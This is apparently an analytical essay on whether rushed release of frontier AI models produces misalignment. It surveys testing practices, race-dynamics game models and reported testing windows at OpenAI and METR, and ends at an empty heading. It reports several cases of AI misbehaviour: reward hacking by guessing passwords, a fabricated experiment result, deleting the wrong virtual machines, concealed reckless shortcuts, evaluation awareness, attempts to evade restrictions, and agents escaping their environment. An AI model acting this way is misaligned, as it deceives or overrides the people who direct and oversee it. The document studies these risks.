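# Rapid deployment of advanced AI models and the risk of misalignment

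## What counts as rapid deployment, alignment testing and misalignment

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build and release the strongest one. Critics argue that this competition leaves too little time to find out how a new model behaves, and that some models are therefore misaligned when released. A misaligned model tends to act against what its developers and users intend, without anyone asking it to. Developers often answer that real use teaches them things no laboratory test can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, describes the company's approach as iterative deployment, in which it starts with conservative safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use.

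This dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Rapid", "tested" and "misaligned" each cover several situations, and people easily mistake evidence about one situation for evidence about another.

### From pretraining to release

Developers begin training a frontier model with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network a huge body of text and adjust the network until it predicts that text well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's pretraining data included public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, usually published at release.) Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring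 behaviour more likely.

Training can introduce faults because a grader can reward the wrong behavior. Some of Fable 5.1's training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. The model could get past the screen and score better by guessing common credentials such as "admin123", so training encouraged guessing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

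Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training. Testers work on these, and the version they examine may not be the one customers get. Anthropic ran most of its alignment tests of Fable 5.1 on the final snapshot but studied the internal workings of an early one. For Claude Mythos Preview, described in an April 2026 system card, Anthropic gave experts in biological and chemical weapons an earlier snapshot because their tests took longer. It then used automated tests to confirm that the two versions had comparable abilities.

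A company's own staff usually get a model first. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, more than a month before the system card appeared. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, when staff use the model, it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely. After external deployment, or release, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for a check before any of these stages. Developers should, it says, have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

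Outside testers also examine some models, often in near-final versions. The testing window is the time between their first access to such a version and its release, and the length of this window is one of the main points in dispute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

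Then the company decides whether to release the model. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies that bear on this decision, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine that set conditions for halting a deployment. The company can also keep checking the model after release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

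### What alignment tests involve and what they use up

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while alignment evaluations test what it tends to do. Tendencies are harder to establish because they may appear only in certain situations. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

The broadest kind of alignment test is the alignment audit, an open-ended search for unintended goals or behaviour. Anthropic has automated much of this work. For Fable 5.1, AI investigators ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator could invent users and tools, rewind a conversation and try again, or give the model under test a real computer in a sandbox. Another AI model then scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Such audits mainly use computing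 power, so a company with enough of it can run many sessions at once.

OpenAI uses a different method called deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with the previous model, removes the last reply, has the new model write one, and counts the bad replies. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and servers, so OpenAI needs another model to imitate the tools' responses. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time. Perfect imitation would give 50%. The method needs computing power and records of relevant past use, which a company entering a new product area may not have.

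Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, can provide evidence that neither method supplies. In one session, an early snapshot of Fable 5.1 reported that its new strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no means of running code. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into English sentences, and the output described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. This is evidence that the model knowingly fabricated the result, whereas the transcript alone would also be consistent with confusion. But Anthropic applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and people then reviewed the patterns that emerged. This kind of interpretability therefore depends on skilled staff and on other tests to identify what they should examine.

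Skilled people are scarce even without rapid deployment. The alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time, including time spent reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand. More staff can shorten such work, up to a point.

Calendar time matters most for rare faults. In internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. If a fault appears once in 10,000 independent trials, testers need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears twice in a million, they need about 1.5 million. Testers can need fewer trials if they can guess what provokes the fault and test those scenarios. Otherwise they must wait for ordinary use to accumulate. Repair also takes time, because a developer that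 retrains a model has to test it again.

### Misalignment, misuse and dangerous capability

During internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user at OpenAI authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working files, some of which may have held unsaved work. This was misalignment because nobody had requested it, but it was fairly modest. OpenAI attributes such cases to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions, and has not seen the model act on a broader misaligned plan.

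In misuse, a person directs the harm, for example by getting a model to help make a biological weapon. A dangerous capability is an ability that could do great damage, whoever or whatever uses it, and even a perfectly aligned model could have one. For example, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

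A developer can therefore test a model extensively for weapons knowledge and still learn little about what it will do when it lacks a password. Release policies are mostly based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. However, METR notes that Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for misalignment.

A model can misbehave less often than an older one and still pose more risk. Tests of Mythos Preview's tendencies alone suggested less risk than with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic nevertheless rated the overall risk from misalignment, though still very low, as higher than for earlier models, because a more capable model gets harder jobs and can do more damage when it goes wrong.

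### Three meanings of "fast"

Complaints about speed may refer to a short testing window, frequent releases or rapid growth in capability. These often, but not always, occur together.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Sonnet 5 on June 30, Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9, bringing the total to at least five models in five months. These dates don't show how long anyone tested each model, since a company can prepare several at once. Not every release was more capable than the models before it, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports no advance on the company's most capable models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 places that model no higher overall than Fable 5. Small, frequent steps might make testing easier, because testers can compare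 each model with one they know well.

Mythos Preview is the reverse case: its capabilities grew faster than Anthropic's previous trend, but the company released it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Capability growth this rapid can make tests fail however long they run. Anthropic checked its training tasks for loopholes before it trained Fable 5.1, but some of the checks used older, weaker models that could not find exploits the new model found, so more time with the same models would have made little difference.

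Rapid deployment can also cause problems other than missed faults. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set Fable 5's safeguards against misuse conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". As a result, the safeguards would sometimes block users' harmless requests.

### The causal claim in four links

The argument that rapid deployment produces harm from misaligned models has four links, and each calls for its own evidence.

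1. Competition shortens testing. Internal documents or testimony would bear on this if they showed a rival's launch moving a release date. So would testing windows that shrink as competition intensifies. A short window proves little by itself, because better tools or more staff could also explain it.
2. Shorter testing misses faults or leaves them unrepaired. The cleanest evidence would come from experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and vary the time, tools or access that testers get. Case histories help when they show that a known test, left out or cut short, would have caught the fault.
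3. Companies therefore deploy more misaligned models. Showing this requires a comparison of models with long and short testing windows on the same measure of misalignment, with some allowance for differences in capability. There are few frontier models to compare, and a developer that looks harder will also report more faults.
4. Deployment turns the fault into harm. Incident records bear on this if they separate a model's own tendencies from misuse and set the number of incidents against the amount of use. Safeguards outside the model can break this link. Fable 5.1 made several attempts in internal use to get around restrictions, and an automatic check on its commands blocked them.

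Someone can accept that companies hurry and still doubt that an extra month of testing would have uncovered much. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company before any release.

### Four outcomes behind "untested deployment"

When a released model misbehaves, critics often conclude that the company did not test it. That is only one of the possibilities.

Sometimes nobody has tested for the fault. Anthropic acknowledged that its audit of Fable 5.1 did not look for subtle misalignment after a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training. The audit also had little coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. Extra time helps with such gaps only if someone uses it to build the missing tests.

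In other cases, testers look for a fault and miss it. Before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour, reckless shortcuts that the model at times tried to conceal, emerged only in later monitored use. Anthropic blamed this partly on the short deadline, which had pushed the team to focus on the most blatant failures. It also cited the difficulty of simulating very long working sessions, the rarity of the worst behaviour, and the small number of people with access, who could not reproduce the variety of real use. More time would have eased only some of these problems.

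A developer may also find a fault and release the model anyway. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The company judged the absolute rate low, released the model and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic also noticed the password fault in Fable 5.1 relatively early in the training run, but removed the faulty tasks only from future runs. In tests, the finished model tried to guess credentials every time it met a login screen without a password. In all three cases the company already knew about the fault, and more time could have allowed it to make a repair if it had chosen to.

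Finally, a developer may find a fault and repair it, at least partly, before release. After a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, Anthropic changed the training of Mythos Preview at several points. Nearly all of the incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved but not free of the tendency to act recklessly, and it urged its partners not to use the model where this could do damage that is hard to reverse.

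## Models of competition and the incentive to cut testing

The causal argument begins with the claim that competition shortens testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a model for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. But companies compete in most industries, and many still test their products thoroughly. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to work out when competition should be expected to reduce safety.

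### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

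A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much worse that outcome is for the team than its own success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success is then just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

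s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or, after rearranging, s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more, without giving the follower a reason to drop its own precautions and win.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader can raise s to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader chose s = 0.8, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.5 and would get nearly 0.5, instead of the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

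Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two. The rule describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. To find the overall risk, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more in the race than cutting corners. Risk always falls as µ rises and as enmity falls.

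The number of teams matters too, and so does what they know about each other. For e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge increases the risk here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. A team that knows nothing must choose one level of precaution for every situation. One exception is that adding teams can reduce the risk slightly when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats many others. Another is that knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity and µ are both low.

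### When caution pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by skipping trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, suggest as the most plausible explanation that regulation, liability and customers penalize companies in established industries for safety failures. AI companies face the same three pressures, but they are weaker.

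Customers reward safety only if the company knows how safe its product is and customers can find out, care about the answer and buy accordingly. An unsafe product then sells for less and damages its maker's reputation. Liability law and regulation are supposed to help when these conditions are not met.

Customers cannot inspect a neural network, so they mostly learn about its faults after release. The developer may not know about them either, and an overconfident company can spend too little on safety without deciding to. Regulation is difficult because regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies can move to another country. Courts can make a company pay for a modest accident, but the damage from a very large one could exceed what the company or any insurer could pay.

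These pressures should therefore work better against some kinds of misalignment than others. When a coding agent deletes the wrong virtual machines, as GPT-5.6 Sol did inside OpenAI, the user notices and has reason to complain, so a company that wants to sell coding agents has a commercial reason to fix the problem. The incentive is much weaker if the harm falls on people who are not customers, or if it builds up slowly and nobody can trace it to one model. Experts disagree about whether the incentives favor caution overall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over several rounds, includes a comment from one expert who predicts that market forces will push firms to release models they privately expect to do great harm. Another expects developers to be careful to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" and the public backlash that would follow.

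Askell and colleagues treat what remains as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful but each has a reason to cut corners. Take two companies, and let p be the probability that one of them assigns to the other being responsible. Its payoff is a if both are responsible, b if it alone is, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Being responsible pays when

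pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation is therefore more likely when trust (p), a or b is higher, and when c or d is lower. For example, let a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 2. Each company then does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the position of today's AI companies. Now suppose that customers leave a careless company when a safer rival is available, so that c falls to 3. Being responsible is then the better choice, but only if p is above two-thirds.

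Companies could build that trust by correcting false beliefs about each other's interests, doing safety research together, letting outsiders inspect more of their work, and rewarding companies that follow common standards. Other industries have tried self-regulation with mixed results. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants through a joint institute, which most observers rate above the chemical industry's equivalent scheme. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear scheme may work better because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

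Competition law could be an obstacle to cooperation on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways AI companies could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. An agreed pause is the most legally awkward because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case could deter companies from cooperating even where the fear is unfounded.

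People inside the companies seem to see their situation in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). One would expect this request from people who want to slow down but do not want to do it alone. The same reasoning applies between countries. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to such calls by saying that America can't pause because China won't. None of this shows that any company has cut a particular test short.

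### Does greater danger slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make everyone careful. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is aligned, gains its value V. The loser gets almost nothing. The probability π that the AGI is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a loss D.

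When the loser's share is exactly zero, the expected payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the two are compared. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π = 0.8, V = 20, I = 10 and D = 100. The leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. With these values of π, I and D, the players race at an expected loss for any V between 12.5 and 37.5, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range. If D rises to 1,000, the bottom stays at 12.5 and the top moves to 262.5.

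Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty that only the player who deploys pays, which would need to be 2D to make that player account for both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold for deployment. The second remedy is to promise the loser a share of the winnings. In the example with D = 100, a 40% share would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together.

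D drops out only because the model assumes that the follower faces the same risk whether it deploys or waits. If one player holds back, the other deploys immediately and just as unsafely. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do not make this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms earn profits continuously, choose their speed at every moment and can pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The leading firm can therefore reduce the risk by pausing for a while.

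In this model, greater risk does slow the race. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pausing to let safety catch up still is. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that also allows stable cooperation when the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain, but objects that it describes the choice before a race begins. That objection seems too strong for AI companies, which can slow down partway through.

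In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Tan predicts that limited disasters of this kind will not deter companies from accelerating. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the idea that companies will race whatever happens, but one case does not refute Tan's prediction.

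The models also differ on the effects of openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams generally take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching and reacting to each other. AI companies also watch and react, so I would not use Armstrong and colleagues' result as an argument for secrecy.

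### How large is the incentive?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

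The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, not measurements. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the advantage of arriving early until racing companies would choose that speed. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Like the other models, this one shows that an incentive to hurry exists under certain assumptions, but none of them measures how large that incentive is in a real company.

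The numbers are still useful for comparing policies within the model. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule while the others remain free to choose, its rivals also slow somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, a much smaller reduction than if the rule applied to everyone. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If such audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would race faster in response and lose part of the benefit, but the risk would still fall to about 54%.

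### Do the assumptions fit product releases?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share the same total, the industry puts more of it into speed and the risk rises.

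This trade-off between speed and safety is only partly real for testing. More computing power can replace some, but not all, of the time that tests take. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers prefer a coding agent that doesn't tamper with their files. Tan's model also assumes that waiting always makes the AI safer. The loopholes in Fable 5.1's training tasks are a counterexample, because the older models used to check for loopholes were too weak to find them. Releasing early gives up little safety when testers would find nothing in the extra time.

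Gan's results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner takes all. If arriving early were half as decisive in the model, racing companies would put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 49% instead of 75%. Today several frontier companies sell competing models, and customers can switch between them. Latecomers can also learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that latecomers' advantages often outweigh those of being first, and they say their own paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. They add that a race without a finishing line can still reward speed if the leaders are close together.

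*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as the models predict. In the experiment, 338 people played a simple race in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

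The researchers had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. The players also had no customers, regulators or colleagues to answer to. I take the experiment as modest evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness, but it does not show how strongly a company would respond.

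The hardest assumption to defend is that a race to AGI resembles monthly releases. Armstrong et al. and Tan each model a single decisive deployment. But a company that releases a model every month or so can hold one back and still compete with the next, and it can correct many faults after release. Repeated competition also makes cooperation easier, because a company that cuts testing can expect its rivals to respond in later releases.

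Frequent releases change both numbers in the formula Δ/e. They shorten the lead, Δ, which leaves less room for safety. But enmity, e, may also be low, because a company might lose only some customers for a few weeks when a rival has a good launch. With a lead of 0.05, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.05 if e = 1, but full safety if e = 0.05. The result depends heavily on e, which nobody has measured.

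In the original model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but in an ordinary market, rivals may gain customers when a company releases an unreliable product. If the follower values the leader's failure at 0.5 instead of 0, with e still at 1 and the lead still at 0.3, waiting becomes more attractive to the follower. By the same calculation, the leader can then choose a safety level of about 0.53 instead of 0.3.

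This suggests that the models of competition overstate the pressure to cut testing before a routine release. They may fit better if a company sees each release as a step towards AGI. A launch brings in revenue and users that help pay for the next AI model, so a delay of a few weeks could seem to such a company to matter much more than the lost sales alone.

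## How long models are tested before release

Determining whether a company has cut a test short requires knowing when testers got a near-final model and when the company released it. Companies seldom publish both dates. Most of what is known comes from journalists' anonymous sources and from the outside tester METR, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI.

### OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of testing, and people have since compared later launches with that figure. According to TechBriefly (2025), testers did not discover some worrying capabilities until two months in. A test of a week or two might well have missed them, which is fairly direct evidence that longer testing helps. But the account is second-hand, and it concerns what GPT-4 could do rather than what it tended to do. GPT-4's testers probably also had to invent many tests that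 later testers can rerun.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is better documented. That July, the Washington Post cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date and that testers then compressed their evaluations into a single week to meet it. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The tests were part of OpenAI's new "preparedness" procedure, which looks for catastrophic risks such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

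A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the GPT-4o tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said the week was sufficient. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

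With that much preparation, the team could do more testing in a week than one might expect, but interpreting the results is harder to speed up. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

In this case the launch date determined the length of the test, but the Post did not establish that OpenAI chose the date because of a competitor. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, make that claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit they filed in August 2025. They allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch forward to May 13 to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. If documents or sworn testimony supported these allegations, they would be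 much better evidence that competition shortened a particular test than anything now on the public record.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said OpenAI shortened testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

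OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further on selected data) to test how much they could help with misuse, such as making a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

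### One to three weeks for METR

METR has published some details of its access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI gave the length of METR's work in its system cards for o3 and, later, GPT-5. The most recent press report, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), draws on interviews with outside testers.

| Model and release date | Reported time | Who tested, and what for | Source |
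|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Testers with early access; dangerous capabilities | Financial Times, in The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's preparedness team; catastrophic risks | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week | METR, on an earlier checkpoint; capabilities | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Staff and outside groups; risks and performance | Financial Times, in City AM |
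| o3, April 2025 | 15 days | METR, on earlier checkpoints; ability to work autonomously | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | METR; autonomy, sabotage and hidden abilities | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | METR, on changing checkpoints; autonomy | METR |
| Models not named, July 2026 | "Days instead of weeks" for some | Outside testers; capabilities | Axios |

METR's testing time varied during 2025, going from one week to about two, then three, then back to two. The large drop was between GPT-4 and all later models, but GPT-4's test was unusually long, which makes it a weak baseline for a trend.

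The two figures for o3 need not conflict. METR's 15 days include work on early checkpoints, while some of the Financial Times' sources may have counted from the arrival of a later version, and a company can give different groups access at different times. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test ...* quotes METR as calling its testing period "relatively short". METR had tried o3 only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step) and expected more effort to bring out higher performance.

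Testing is difficult partly because testers need time to work out why a model failed a task. The model may lack the ability, or a faulty tool that testers could fix may have caused the failure. When METR's access to OpenAI's o1 models ended in 2024, many of the failures it saw still looked fixable, so it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

Almost every row in the table is about capabilities. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) again concentrated on capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Apollo Research tested o3 and GPT-5 for deceptive behaviour, collecting more than 4,600 samples across 26 evaluations for GPT-5. OpenAI gives no dates for this work, so the length of the testing window is unknown for some of the tests most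 relevant to misalignment.

### Why two weeks can be less than two weeks

Problems during testing can reduce the usable time, as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second checkpoint was to count as final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, all of METR's published results date from after the bug notice, so about half of the two weeks had passed before METR could collect its main results.

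Even testers who finish on time may have evaluated a different version of the model from the one released. The American and British government AI safety institutes evaluated o1 before its release and cautioned that an updated version might give different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Access to a model's chain of thought also helps testers detect misalignment, since a model can plan a deception there that its final answer does not reveal. METR looked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in o3's outputs and found none, but OpenAI acknowledged that sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable there. METR could read GPT-5's reasoning in some assessments, and found that the model sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach accordingly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the raw reasoning and the final checkpoint. Access to reasoning thus improved over this period,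 while testing windows did not clearly lengthen. A tester could reasonably prefer two weeks with the reasoning to four weeks without it.

Calendar time is a poor measure of testing effort. Before GPT-5's release, the research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the model's safeguards against misuse, while 19 biologists working for OpenAI spent about 380 hours over ten days. More testers can make up for a short testing period if they all have access to the model. According to Axios, however, outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, and they reach the cap before they can run large evaluations.

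Tests are also becoming more expensive. Bigger tests use more computing power, and harder ones need material that models have not seen. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. The price of unpublished flaws affects tests of hacking ability much more than tests of alignment.

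### Testing by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, and the outsiders "have to stay on their good side".

OpenAI has published parts of its contracts with testers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers sign confidentiality agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company offers to pay all testers regardless of what they find, though some decline. The contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so a tester who found something alarming before release would generally need OpenAI's written approval to tell the public.

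METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of models from companies. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. By informal agreement, they checked only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

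The arrangement gives testers a reason to soften any public criticism of how much time they had, though there is no sign here that OpenAI suppressed a finding.

A company's own staff also test models under deadlines. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model used this way could distort the tests meant to detect its misalignment. Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 posed a meaningful risk of this kind, and nothing suggests that the model tampered with anything. The disclosure is still useful evidence because the developer itself said that time pressure had affected how it tested the model.

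### A new model every two weeks

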